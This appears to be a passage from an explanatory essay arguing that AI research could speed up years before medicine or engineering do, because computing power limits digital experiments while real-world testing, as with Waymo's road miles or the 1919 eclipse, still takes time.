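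AI research is mostly digital, so its experiments are mainly limited by computing power. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is a little more than tripling each year. More efficient software also allows more experiments on existing chips. If researchers halve the computing power a training run needs, they can do twice as many runs. But some discoveries can be checked only at full size, as Anthropic found when its agents' method worked less well on larger models. How quickly those can be checked depends on how many large training runs a company can afford.

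Outside computing, the delays are longer. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* explains why game-playing programs are a poor guide to what simulation can do elsewhere. Simulated chess is the same game as real chess, but launching a simulated rocket is a different and probably easier problem than launching a real one, because the simulation's designers can include only the kinds of failure they already know about. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven 20 billion miles in simulation by 2021, but it also needed 20 million miles on real roads, partly to make the simulation realistic. Its cars crashed much less often than people do but still had trouble following directions from police officers.

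An explosion in AI research could therefore happen years before comparable advances in medicine or engineering. Alexander's FAQ describes a hypothetical Einstein who thinks two hundred times faster and has a revolutionary idea about every nine days instead of every five years. Astronomers would still have had to wait for the eclipse of May 1919 to check whether the Sun bends starlight as he predicted.
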